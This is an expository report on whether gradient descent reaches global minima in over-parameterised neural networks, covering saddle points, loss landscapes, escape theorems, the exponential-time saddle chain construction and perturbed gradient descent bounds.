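# Does Gradient Descent Reach Global Minima in Over-Parameterised Neural Networks? Saddle Points, Benign Landscapes and Wide-Network Proofs

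## Training loss, gradient descent and critical points

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training means choosing the weights so that the network's outputs match a set of examples. The training loss is the average error on those examples, as a function of the weights. The usual training method, gradient descent, repeatedly computes how the loss changes with each weight and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For almost every network the loss is non-convex, so it can have dips and flat places where gradient descent stops well above the lowest point. Gradient descent still often drives the training loss of large networks to zero, and explaining why has been a major topic in deep learning theory for the past decade.

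### The loss of a two-layer network

Du, Zhai and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, work with a network that fits on one line. It sends an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers, through $m$ hidden neurons and adds up the results:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^{m}a_r\,\sigma(w_r^\top x),\qquad \sigma(z)=\max(z,0).$$

Hidden neuron $r$ has a vector of input weights $w_r$ and a single output weight $a_r$. The function $\sigma$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU: it passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. In the simplest version the output weights stay fixed at random values of $+1$ or $-1$, and training changes only the hidden weights, written together as $W$. For $n$ training examples $(x_i,y_i)$ the squared training loss is

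$$L(W)=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_i)-y_i\bigr)^2 .$$

(Du and colleagues take the sum rather than the average, which only rescales the step size.) The loss is zero exactly when the network reproduces every label. One step of gradient descent replaces each $w_r$ by

$$w_r-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_r},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_r}=\frac{1}{n\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_i)-y_i\bigr)\,a_r\,x_i\,\mathbb{1}\{w_r^\top x_i\ge 0\}.$$

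Here $\eta>0$ is the step size. The last factor is 1 if neuron $r$ is active on example $i$ and 0 otherwise, so each example shifts only the neurons active on it, along $x_i$ and in proportion to the current error. Practitioners mostly use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the sum from a small random batch of examples at each step.

### Why a small enough step lowers the loss

The gradient $\nabla L$ is the vector of first derivatives of the loss, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. The Hessian $\nabla^2L$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Its eigenvalues measure curvature, so the loss surface bends upward along an eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue and downward along one with a negative eigenvalue.

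The gradient describes the surface accurately only near the current point, so the safe step size depends on how fast the gradient changes. A loss is $\beta$-smooth, or has a $\beta$-Lipschitz gradient, if $\|\nabla L(u)-\nabla L(v)\|\le\beta\|u-v\|$ for all weight settings $u$ and $v$. Smoothness caps how far the loss can rise above its straight-line approximation:

$$L(u+h)\le L(u)+\langle\nabla L(u),h\rangle+\frac{\beta}{2}\|h\|^2 .$$

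The proof of this "descent lemma" in *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) takes two lines. Write the change in loss as the integral of the slope along the segment from $u$ to $u+h$. A fraction $t$ of the way along, the gradient differs from its starting value by at most $\beta t\|h\|$, and integrating $t$ from 0 to 1 produces the factor one half. Now let $h$ be a gradient step, $h=-\eta\nabla L(u)$:

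$$L\bigl(u-\eta\nabla L(u)\bigr)\le L(u)-\eta\Bigl(1-\frac{\beta\eta}{2}\Bigr)\|\nabla L(u)\|^2 .$$

If $\eta\le1/\beta$, the bracket is at least one half, and every step lowers the loss by at least $\frac{\eta}{2}\|\nabla L(u)\|^2$. The loss still falls for any step size below $2/\beta$ (*Optimization with First Order Algorithms*, 2024), but the guaranteed drop is largest at $1/\beta$.

This argument does not use convexity. Since the loss cannot go below zero, the drops add up to at most the starting loss $L_0$, so within $K$ steps gradient descent must pass a point with $\|\nabla L\|^2\le 2L_0/(\eta K)$. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) warns that this guarantee of a small gradient may be of limited use, because the loss at such a point can be far above its minimum.

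The lemma does not fully apply to the ReLU network, because the loss has kinks where a neuron switches on or off for some example. Between kinks, the outputs are linear in $W$ and the loss is a convex quadratic. If the inputs have length 1, the smoothness constant of this quadratic is at most 1 at any width, so a step size of 1 is safe as long as no neuron switches. The difficulty and all of the non-convexity in this set-up come from the switching.

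### Critical points, with a picture

A critical point is a weight setting where the gradient is zero, so that gradient descent started there never moves. Sun, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks*, give the standard definitions:

- A global minimum is a weight setting whose loss no other setting beats.
- A local minimum is a setting that no point in some small neighbourhood beats. The neighbours may tie with it, so a point on a flat floor counts.
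- A saddle is a critical point that is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum.

A spurious local minimum is a local minimum whose loss is higher than the global minimum.

If the loss is height in a mountain region, the lowest valley floor is the global minimum and the bed of a high mountain lake is a spurious local minimum. A pass between two peaks is a saddle, because the ground rises towards the peaks on either side and falls away along the road in both directions.

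Sun and colleagues use a toy network with two weights and loss $(vw-1)^2$. Its global minima form the curve $vw=1$, where the loss is zero. The only other critical point is the origin, where the loss is 1 and the Hessian has eigenvalues $2$ and $-2$. Moving from the origin along $v=w$ lowers the loss, and moving along $v=-w$ raises it, so the origin is a saddle. If gradient descent starts at $v=0.5$, $w=-0.5$ with a small step size, every step keeps $v=-w$ and shrinks both weights towards zero, so the loss falls from 1.5625 towards 1 but never below it. The descent lemma holds throughout. A start slightly off that line ends on the curve $vw=1$ instead.

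Adding a ReLU to the same example, which makes the loss $(1-v\,\sigma(w))^2$, creates spurious local minima. When $w$ is negative, the neuron outputs zero, and small changes to either weight leave the loss at 1, although its lowest value is 0.

The eigenvalues of the Hessian usually determine the type of a critical point. The point is a local minimum if they are all positive, a local maximum if they are all negative, and a saddle if some are positive and others negative. If some are zero, the Hessian may not determine the type. For example, $x^3$ and $x^4$ both have zero slope and curvature at the origin, but only $x^4$ has a minimum there. Much of the theory depends on whether saddles are strict, meaning that they have a negative eigenvalue, because gradient descent leaves strict saddles far more easily than others.

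### Why the loss is non-convex

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex function is global, so gradient descent cannot end at a local minimum that is worse than the global one. Neural networks lose convexity because swapping two hidden neurons, together with their input and output weights, changes the weight vector but not the function. In a network with $d-1$ hidden layers of $n$ neurons each, every global minimum with distinct neurons belongs to a set of $(n!)^{d-1}$ equivalent minima (Brea, Simsek and colleagues, 2019, *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles*). For a single hidden layer of ten neurons, the set contains 3,628,800 minima.

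The point halfway between two copies of a global minimum is generally not a global minimum, as it would be if the loss were convex. For example, leaving out the scaling factor, two ReLU neurons with output weights 1 and input weights $1$ and $-1$ compute $|x|$ and fit the examples $(1,1)$ and $(-1,1)$ exactly. Swapping the neurons gives input weights $-1$ and $1$ and the same exact fit. The average of the two networks has both input weights at zero, so it outputs zero everywhere and has a loss of one half.

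The training loss is usually non-convex even without the ReLU. Cohen and Razin (2024), in *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks*, consider networks that only multiply matrices together, and so compute linear functions. The gradient is zero when all the weights are zero. If the loss were convex, that point would be a global minimum, but a network that always outputs zero is rarely the best fit.

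### How bad the worst case is

Without further assumptions, finding the global minimum of a non-convex function is hopeless, and there are two separate reasons.

An algorithm that learns about a function only from its value and derivatives at chosen points can miss the minimum, because the function can be flat everywhere except for one small pit. *Greedy Adversarial Equilibrium* (2020) gives a precise lower bound. For any deterministic algorithm of this kind, there is a function of $d$ variables, with an 8-Lipschitz gradient and its minimum within distance 10 of the origin, on which the algorithm needs at least $2^d$ queries to get within $1/(2e)\approx0.18$ of the lowest value. The function's values span at most $1/e\approx0.37$. With 100 variables, the algorithm needs at least about $10^{30}$ queries, and networks have millions of weights. A similar bound holds for randomised algorithms.

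The other reason is computational, and it applies even to functions with a short explicit formula. *Recent Theoretical Advances in Non-Convex Optimization* (Danilova, Dvurechensky and colleagues, 2020) describes a degree-four polynomial, built from a list of whole numbers, whose minimum is zero exactly when the list splits into two groups with equal sums. Deciding whether such a split exists is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

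Training a neural network to optimality can also be NP-hard. The earliest such result listed in *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) is Blum and Rivest's proof for networks with two hidden neurons that output only 0 or 1. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2023) shows that training a two-layer ReLU network to optimality is NP-hard even when each input has only two numbers.

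These theorems have limited relevance to large networks because they concern worst-case data sets and networks with too few neurons to fit every data set. The hardness disappears when a two-layer ReLU network has one hidden neuron per example, because a direct construction then reaches zero loss. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) gives such a construction with $2n+d$ weights for $n$ inputs of dimension $d$. It projects the inputs onto a direction that gives them $n$ different values, places one neuron's threshold just below each value, and solves a triangular system of $n$ linear equations for the output weights. The construction works for any labels, provided that the inputs are distinct.

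An over-parameterised network has more weights than it needs to fit the training data, so it can reach zero loss. Over-parameterisation also changes the shape of the set of global minima. Suppose a network is just large enough to reach zero loss, and its zero-loss weights are unique except for swapping neurons within a layer. According to *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021), adding one neuron to each hidden layer connects these separate solutions into a single zero-loss set. But the existence of zero-loss weights does not explain why gradient descent reaches them.

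### Networks fit even random labels

In 2016, Zhang and colleagues tested whether gradient descent succeeds because real images in the same class look alike, making the loss easy to minimise. They took CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes with 50,000 training examples, replaced every label with a random one, and trained ordinary image networks using stochastic gradient descent with unchanged settings. The table gives their results without data augmentation or weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

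| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 85.75% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 100.0% | 99.82% | 76.07% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 52.39% | 10.48% |
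| One hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 100.0% | 99.34% | 50.51% | 10.61% |

Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer. The networks also fit the training data when the images were replaced with random noise. On ImageNet, which has over a million images and 1,000 classes, an Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels without retuning. However, AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on random labels.

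I think this is the most useful single fact in the subject, because it shows that any explanation of why training reaches zero loss is incomplete if it relies on the labels following a sensible rule.

In the experiment, the Inception network fits every training example whether the labels are true or random. On new images, it scores about 86% after training on true labels and about 10%, the same as guessing, after training on random ones. Reaching a global minimum of the training loss therefore does not guarantee accuracy on new data. Cohen and Razin split the theory of deep learning into expressiveness (whether good weights exist), optimisation (whether training finds them) and generalisation (whether the result works on unseen examples). The literature on generalisation is large and unsettled. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) argues that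 the popular explanation, that training favours "simple" solutions, still lacks a theorem connecting that kind of simplicity to accuracy on new data. This report covers only optimisation.

### Two kinds of explanation

Landscape arguments study the whole loss surface before considering the algorithm. They try to prove that every local minimum is global and that every saddle has a direction of negative curvature. Du and colleagues note that, for smooth losses with both properties, earlier work had already shown that gradient descent with added noise finds a global minimum in polynomial time. Sun and colleagues split the loss left after training into a part that remains because training stopped early and a part that would remain even if training ran forever. Landscape results address the second part, which is zero if training converges to a local minimum and every local minimum is global. How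 long training takes needs a separate argument.

Trajectory arguments fix a network width, a random starting point and a step size, then follow the weights during training. Du and colleagues track the network's $n$ predictions rather than its weights. They show that if the network is wide enough, each hidden neuron's weights stay close to their starting values and the loss shrinks by a constant factor per step. They use a condition closely related to the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality, which bounds the excess loss by a multiple of the squared gradient norm. The proof holds even if the loss surface has bad local minima away from this path.

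A landscape theorem has to hold everywhere, including regions that training never visits, and this requirement is often too strong. Cohen and Razin show that linear networks with three or more layers have a saddle at the origin where the Hessian is zero, so the general theorems about strict saddles do not apply. They still prove convergence to a global minimum from suitable starting points by analysing the training trajectory. Trajectory theorems, however, depend on assumptions about width and starting point, and the early proofs require widths far beyond those used in practice. Neither approach fully accounts for training in practice. Bach (2025), in *Optimization in Machine Learning*, still lists as an open problem why two reasonably wide hidden layers are enough to reach the global optimum reliably.

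## Why gradient descent avoids strict saddles, and how long it can take

A strict saddle is a critical point whose Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, like the origin of the toy loss $(vw-1)^2$. The definition also includes local maxima with downward curvature, but training should not end at those either. Each gradient descent step magnifies even a tiny displacement from the saddle along a direction of negative curvature.

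### One saddle, step by step

The function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1^2-x_2^2$ has a single critical point, a strict saddle at the origin. Its gradient is $(2x_1,-2x_2)$, so a gradient step of size $1/4$ gives

$$x_1\to\tfrac12x_1,\qquad x_2\to\tfrac32x_2 .$$

*Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) uses this example and treats the square where both coordinates lie between $-1$ and $1$ as the saddle's neighbourhood. Gradient descent leaves the square once $|x_2|$ exceeds 1. This takes about $5.7k$ steps when $x_2$ starts at $10^{-k}$, for example 18 steps from one thousandth and 35 from one millionth.

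Gradient descent stays in the square forever only if it starts with $x_2=0$ exactly. These starting points form a line segment, which has zero area, so a uniformly random start in the square has zero probability of landing on it. Starts very near the segment take longer to leave the square, but they are rare. A uniformly random start takes three steps to leave on average, and the chance of needing more than 34 is about one in a million.

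The same calculation works for a quadratic function of any number of variables. Each step multiplies the coordinate along an eigenvector by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue and $\eta$ the step size. For a small step size, coordinates with positive eigenvalues shrink and those with negative eigenvalues grow.

### The theorem of 2016

A training loss is only roughly quadratic near a saddle, and training starts far away from it. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, proved that the conclusion survives under these assumptions:

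- The function $f$ is twice continuously differentiable and its gradient is $\beta$-Lipschitz.
- The step size is constant, positive and smaller than $1/\beta$.
- The starting point is random and its distribution has a density, as a Gaussian does, so that any set of zero volume has probability zero.

Gradient descent then has zero probability of converging to a given strict saddle. If all saddles are strict and isolated, there are at most countably many, so the probability of converging to any of them is also zero.

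To conclude that gradient descent reaches a local minimum, we must also assume that the iterates converge to a point, rather than run off to infinity or wander. Lee and colleagues show that this holds if either the critical points are isolated and each set of points with $f\le c$ is closed and bounded, or $f$ is analytic (locally equal to a power series) and the iterates stay bounded.

The proof treats one step of gradient descent as a map, $g(x)=x-\eta\nabla f(x)$. Critical points of $f$ are exactly the points that $g$ leaves in place. The derivative of $g$ is $I-\eta\nabla^2f$, which has an eigenvalue above 1 at a strict saddle, so $g$ stretches space in at least one direction there.

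By the stable manifold theorem, a classical result about repeated maps, every strict saddle has a neighbourhood $B$ and a smooth surface passing through the saddle. Any trajectory that stays in $B$ forever lies on this surface. The dimension of the surface is the number of non-negative Hessian eigenvalues. At least one eigenvalue is negative, so the surface has lower dimension than the whole space and zero volume. In the quadratic example, the surface is the $x_1$ axis.

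Now suppose gradient descent converges to the saddle from some starting point, inside or outside $B$. After some finite number of steps $T$, the iterates stay in $B$ and therefore lie on the surface. So every bad starting point is one that $T$ applications of $g$ carry onto the surface, for some $T=0,1,2,\dots$.

The limit on the step size guarantees that these sets also have zero volume. If $g(x)=g(y)$, then $x-y=\eta(\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(y))$, so $\|x-y\|\le\eta\beta\|x-y\|$. Since $\eta\beta<1$, this means $x=y$. Lee and colleagues also show that $g$ reaches every point of the space and that its inverse is differentiable. The inverse therefore maps sets of zero volume to sets of zero volume, and a countable union of such sets still has zero volume.

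### Assumptions that networks break

Most networks violate the Lipschitz condition. In the toy loss $(vw-1)^2$, the curvature along $v$ is $2w^2$, which has no upper limit. The curvature is also unbounded whenever training changes two layers that multiply each other. Saddles of ReLU networks are often not isolated. Doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weight leaves the network's function unchanged, so a saddle with a non-zero neuron usually lies on a curve of saddles. The 2016 proof does not cover such saddles, because uncountably many sets of zero volume can together fill a region.

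*Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (Panageas and Piliouras, 2016) removed the requirement that saddles be isolated and handled some functions without a globally Lipschitz gradient. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2017) gives a short version of the argument for a continuum of saddles. The argument for the neighbourhood $B$ of one saddle also applies to trajectories that converge to other saddles inside $B$, and countably many such neighbourhoods are enough to cover all the strict saddles. The same proof works for several related methods, such as block coordinate descent, which updates one group of variables at a time.

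The strongest version so far is in Musat and Boumal (2025), *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too*. It covers every twice continuously differentiable function, with no Lipschitz condition, and almost every positive step size. They show with an example that the result does not hold for every step size. Let $f$ equal $\frac12(x_1^2-x_2^2)$ within distance 1 of the origin and $\frac12(x_1^2+x_2^2)$ beyond distance 2, with a smooth transition between. The gradient at any point $x$ beyond distance 2 is $x$ itself, so a step of size 1 from there lands exactly on the saddle at the origin. With a step size of 0.99, the step lands at $0.01x$, and from there gradient descent almost always moves away.

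Such collapses require the matrix $I-\eta\nabla^2f(x)$ to be singular on a set of positive volume. For a fixed $x$, its determinant is a polynomial in $\eta$ that equals 1 at $\eta=0$, so it vanishes for only finitely many step sizes. Therefore, for almost every step size, the matrix is singular only on a set of zero volume, which is enough for the proof.

The smoothness conditions exclude ReLU losses, which have kinks and so are not twice differentiable. *Gradient descent provably escapes saddle points* (Cheridito, Jentzen and Rossmannek, 2022) relaxes these conditions enough to cover ReLU networks with one hidden layer, but only for affine target functions (a linear function plus a constant) and for most saddles rather than all. Strictness is also essential, since gradient descent on $x^3$ converges to the non-strict critical point at zero from a whole interval of starting points.

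### Why the theorem gives no rate

Gradient descent from a random start has zero probability of converging to a strict saddle, but it can spend arbitrarily long near one. For any $N$, the starting points that stay near the saddle for more than $N$ steps fill a region of positive volume around the stable surface. Lee and colleagues proved convergence rates in 2016 for the final approach to a local minimum. For instance, the distance to the minimum shrinks geometrically if the loss satisfies the PL inequality nearby. These rates don't limit the time gradient descent takes to reach that final stage.

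Gradient descent usually escapes a single strict saddle quickly. Dixit, Gürbüzbalaban and Bajwa (2021) show in *Boundary Conditions for Linear Exit Time Gradient Trajectories Around Saddle Points* that a trajectory leaves a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around a strict saddle within $O(\log(1/\varepsilon))$ steps if it enters with a large enough component along the escaping directions. A long delay therefore requires something to shrink this component before the trajectory arrives.

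Du, Lee and colleagues first shrink the escaping coordinate, $x_2$, with a slope. They extend the quadratic example so that $f=-4x_1+x_2^2$ for $x_1<-2$. With step size $1/4$, each step on the slope moves $x_1$ one unit towards the saddle and halves $x_2$. After a slope of length $R$, $x_2$ is about $2^{-R}$ times its original size, and leaving the saddle takes about $1.7R$ steps. They call this example unnatural because an exponential delay requires an exponentially distant start. But a saddle can also shrink coordinates, and those may be the ones gradient descent needs to leave the next saddle.

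### How the delays compound

Their main construction puts saddles in a chain. The version with two saddles uses constants $\lambda>\gamma>0$ and three regions:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\begin{cases}-\gamma x_1^2+\lambda x_2^2 & 0\le x_1\le1,\ 0\le x_2\le1\\ \lambda(x_1-2)^2-\gamma x_2^2 & 1\le x_1\le3,\ 0\le x_2\le1\\ \lambda(x_1-2)^2+\lambda(x_2-2)^2 & 1\le x_1\le3,\ 1\le x_2\le3\end{cases}$$

There are saddles at $(0,0)$ and $(2,0)$ and a minimum at $(2,2)$. Gradient descent leaves $(0,0)$ along $x_1$ and leaves $(2,0)$ along $x_2$.

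Suppose $x_1$ takes $t_1$ steps to reach 1. Each of those steps multiplies $x_2$ by $1-2\eta\lambda \le e^{-2\eta\lambda}$. Near $(2,0)$, each step multiplies $x_2$ by $1+2\eta\gamma \le e^{2\eta\gamma}$. Growing $x_2$ back to its initial size therefore takes at least $(\lambda/\gamma)t_1$ further steps, so leaving both saddles takes at least $(1+\lambda/\gamma)\,t_1$ steps in total.

With a third saddle, the coordinate $x_3$ shrinks during all the steps spent at the first two, and regrowing it takes at least $\lambda/\gamma$ times that many steps. Each additional saddle therefore multiplies the total by at least $1+\lambda/\gamma$, so a chain of $d$ saddles takes at least $(1+\lambda/\gamma)^{d-1}$ times as long as the first saddle alone.

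The table applies this to saddles with the same curvatures as the earlier example, so each step halves the later coordinates and multiplies the escaping one by 1.5. Every coordinate starts at 0.1, and the calculation ignores the transitions between regions.

| Saddle | Escaping coordinate on arrival | Steps to leave | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 16 | 22 |
| 3 | $2.4\times10^{-8}$ | 44 | 66 |
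| 4 | $1.4\times10^{-21}$ | 119 | 185 |
| 5 | $2.0\times10^{-57}$ | 322 | 507 |

Gradient descent takes about 75,000 steps to pass ten such saddles. If random noise raised the escaping coordinate to 0.01 at every saddle after the start, it would pass each of those saddles in about 12 steps and all ten in fewer than 120.

The three-region function jumps at the borders, so Du, Lee and colleagues join the regions with polynomials that match the function's values and first two derivatives on both sides. In $d$ dimensions this gives a bent tube with $d$ saddles along it and one minimum at its end. They reflect the tube across every coordinate axis, which produces $2^d$ tubes with one minimum each, and then extend the function smoothly to the whole space. The extension may add critical points, but gradient descent never leaves the tubes, so it never reaches them.

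For this function and a uniformly random start in the cube $[-1,1]^d$, they prove the following:

- With probability one, plain gradient descent with step size at most one over the smoothness constant stays at least a constant distance from every local minimum for a number of steps exponential in $d$.
- With probability at least $1-e^{-d}$, perturbed gradient descent comes within any chosen distance $\epsilon$ of a local minimum in a number of steps polynomial in $d$ and $1/\epsilon$.

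Every starting point in the cube leads plain gradient descent into a tube, so none of them avoids the slowdown. With the paper's constants, $\lambda=e$ and $\gamma=1$, the lower bound is $3.72^{\,d-1}$ steps, which is about 136,000 for $d=10$ and about $10^{28}$ for $d=50$. This is consistent with the 2016 theorem, because gradient descent still reaches a minimum eventually.

They ran both methods on this function in 5 and 10 dimensions with several values of $\lambda$ and a step size of $1/(4\lambda)$. The loss curves have a flat stretch for each saddle. For plain gradient descent, the stretches lengthen by a roughly constant factor, which is larger when $\lambda/\gamma$ is larger. For perturbed gradient descent, the stretches stay about equally long, and the method finished sooner in every run. These runs confirm the calculation but don't show how often real training losses have this shape.

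### How natural the construction is

The example is ordinary in some respects. Its values, gradient and Hessian have bounds that grow only polynomially with $d$, and starting uniformly in a cube is common practice. The result also extends to any starting distribution with most of its mass in some box, including a Gaussian, because Du, Lee and colleagues shift and stretch the function to fit that box. But they choose the function after the distribution, so the theorem does not show that every sensible start fails on one fixed function.

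The minima lie about 10.9 from zero in each coordinate, well outside the starting cube. Du, Lee and colleagues reply that the end point of training often lies away from the region where random starts concentrate. They leave open whether gradient descent can be as slow when the minimum is inside that region, though they expect a similar construction to show that it can.

The most artificial feature is how the saddles are aligned. The direction that leads out of each saddle must be a shrinking direction at every earlier one. If it were flat or growing there, the delays would not multiply.

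Phase retrieval is a natural problem where the useful direction grows from early on. The task is to recover a vector of $n$ unknowns from the squares of its inner products with known measurement vectors, which amounts to training a single neuron with a quadratic activation. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2018) proved in *Gradient Descent with Random Initialization* that, with slightly more random Gaussian measurements than unknowns, plain gradient descent from a random start reaches relative accuracy $\epsilon$ in on the order of $\log n+\log(1/\epsilon)$ steps. The start has a component of order $1/\sqrt n$ along the true vector, which grows exponentially and becomes dominant within a few tens of steps. After the first few steps, the trajectory moves steadily away from the saddles. In experiments with up to 1,000 unknowns, gradient descent reached five-digit accuracy within about 200 steps.

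Delays also compound in softmax policy gradient, a standard reinforcement learning method that improves a decision rule by gradient ascent on its expected reward, although again in a problem built to produce them. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs a chain of states in which the time to learn a good action at one state is at least of the order of the time needed two states earlier, raised to the power 1.5. The total time grows faster than exponentially with the length of the chain, even with exact gradients and a uniform start.

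When training starts from very small weights, gradient descent on a neural network often moves from one saddle to the next, and the loss alternates between long plateaus and sharp drops. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists proofs of this pattern for linear networks and for two-layer networks on particular data, and describes the full course of training in deeper networks as an open problem. A sequence of plateaus does not by itself imply exponential time, because the wait would also have to multiply from one plateau to the next. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) finds that in deep networks with a single output, several features of the target contribute to one joint escape from the saddle at the origin, rather than a series of separate ones. That saddle need not be strict, so neither the 2016 theorem nor the exponential lower bound applies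 to it directly.

Stochastic gradient descent is noisy because it chooses examples at random. Du, Lee and colleagues expect that this noise does not remove the exponential worst case in general, because it may be missing in the direction that leads out of a saddle. If the noise has at least a fixed variance in every direction, polynomial time is enough to escape.

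## Perturbed gradient descent

Perturbed gradient descent, which adds a little random noise to gradient descent, gets through the chain of saddles above without the delay at one saddle lengthening the delay at the next. The bounds on the number of steps it needs hold for every sufficiently smooth loss and barely grow with the number of weights.

### Approximate second-order stationary points

In finitely many steps, gradient descent usually gets near a critical point without reaching it, so a bound needs tolerances. Let $f$ be the loss, $\ell$ its smoothness constant (written $\beta$ above) and $\Delta$ the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. The Hessian must also change at a limited rate: $\|\nabla^2f(u)-\nabla^2f(v)\|\le\rho\|u-v\|$ for all $u$ and $v$. A point $x$ is then an $\varepsilon$-second-order stationary point if

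$$\|\nabla f(x)\|\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad\lambda_{\min}\bigl(\nabla^2f(x)\bigr)\ge-\sqrt{\rho\varepsilon},$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue.

The square root in $\sqrt{\rho\varepsilon}$ makes the gradient and curvature tolerances equally strict. Suppose the Hessian at $x$ has an eigenvalue $-\gamma$, and we move a distance $s$ along its eigenvector in whichever direction is not initially uphill. The loss changes by at most $-\gamma s^2/2+\rho s^3/6$, since the curvature changes at a rate of at most $\rho$. At $s=2\gamma/\rho$ the loss drops by at least $2\gamma^3/(3\rho^2)$, which equals $\frac23\sqrt{\varepsilon^3/\rho}$ when $\gamma=\sqrt{\rho\varepsilon}$. Following a slope of $\varepsilon$ for a distance $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\rho}$ also lowers the loss by about $\sqrt{\varepsilon^3/\rho}$. Some authors set the two tolerances separately.

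A point can meet both conditions without being near a local minimum. The origin is a non-strict critical point of $x^3$ and meets them for every $\varepsilon$. With $\rho=1$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$, the curvature tolerance is 0.01, so a strict saddle whose most negative Hessian eigenvalue is $-0.005$ also meets them. Spurious local minima always meet them. The points that meet both conditions are all approximate global minima only if the loss has a suitable landscape.

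### The first polynomial bound

Ge, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Escaping From Saddle Points*, proved that noisy stochastic gradient descent reaches a local minimum in polynomial time if every point of the loss surface satisfies at least one of these conditions:

- The gradient norm is at least $\varepsilon$.
- The Hessian has an eigenvalue of at most $-\gamma$.
- The point lies within $\delta$ of a local minimum, and within $2\delta$ of that minimum all curvatures are at least some $\alpha>0$.

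The last condition rules out flat valleys of minima. The toy loss $(vw-1)^2$ fails it, because the Hessian at the global minimum $v=w=1$ has eigenvalues 4 and 0. Over-parameterised networks usually fail it for the same reason, so later work mostly aims for second-order stationarity, which does not require isolated minima.

Their algorithm adds a random vector of length 1 to the stochastic gradient at every step. It gets within a distance $\kappa$ of a local minimum in on the order of $1/\kappa^4$ steps, up to logarithmic factors. The proof assigns each stretch of the run to one of the three conditions. With step size $\eta$, a large gradient lowers the expected loss by about $\eta^2$ in one step. Near a saddle, the loss falls by about $\eta$ within roughly $1/\eta$ steps. Ge and colleagues show this by comparing the run with one on the local quadratic approximation. The loss therefore falls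 by about $\eta^2$ per step in both cases. Since the loss is bounded, the run comes close to a local minimum within about $1/\eta^2$ steps, and it then stays there with high probability.

This bound hides a factor that is polynomial in the number of weights $d$. Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, put this factor at $d^4$ or more, which is at least $10^{24}$ for a million weights. Gradient descent can find a small gradient in a number of steps that doesn't depend on $d$, so they asked whether avoiding saddles must take so many more.

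### Two forms of the algorithm

In the simpler form, the noise is present at every step:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta\bigl(\nabla f(x_t)+\xi_t\bigr),$$

where $\xi_t$ is a Gaussian vector with the same variance in every direction and a typical length $r$. Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues (2019), in *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning*, set $\eta$ to about $1/\ell$ and $r$ to about $\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors. The noise need not be Gaussian. It needs light tails and some minimum variance in every direction.

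The other form takes plain gradient steps until the gradient norm falls to a threshold. It then moves the weights to a random point in a small ball around their current position and takes plain steps again for a fixed waiting time before it may add more noise. The 2017 version stops if the loss has not fallen by a set amount when the waiting time ends, and returns the point it had reached before adding the noise. The failure to escape is evidence that this point was not a saddle with strong negative curvature.

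For both forms, the theorem is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, perturbed gradient descent visits an $\varepsilon$-second-order stationary point within

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\ell\Delta}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

steps. The tilde hides constants and powers of logarithms of $d$, $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the other quantities. Apart from those factors, plain gradient descent has the same bound for finding a small gradient, with no check on curvature. Jin and colleagues also showed in 2017 that if the loss is strongly convex around its minima, the dependence on accuracy improves from $1/\varepsilon^2$ to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

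The guarantee covers only saddles, because the noise is too weak to move the weights out of a local minimum. According to the 2019 paper, a method with this little noise needs, in the worst case, a number of steps exponential in $d$ to explore the whole surface.

### Why a small random move is enough

The 2019 paper gives a short proof for the form that adds noise only at small gradients. It uses the step size $\eta=1/\ell$ and draws the noise uniformly from a ball of radius $\eta r$, with

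$$r=\frac{\varepsilon}{400\,\iota^3},\qquad \tau=\frac{\ell}{\sqrt{\rho\varepsilon}}\,\iota,\qquad F=\frac{1}{50\,\iota^3}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon^3}{\rho}},\qquad S=\frac{1}{4\iota}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{\rho}}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the waiting time, $F$ is a drop in the loss, $S$ is a distance, and $\iota$ is a logarithmic factor whose value is set last.

By the descent lemma, a step at a point with gradient norm above $\varepsilon$ lowers the loss by at least $\varepsilon^2/(2\ell)$, so there can be at most $2\ell\Delta/\varepsilon^2$ such steps.

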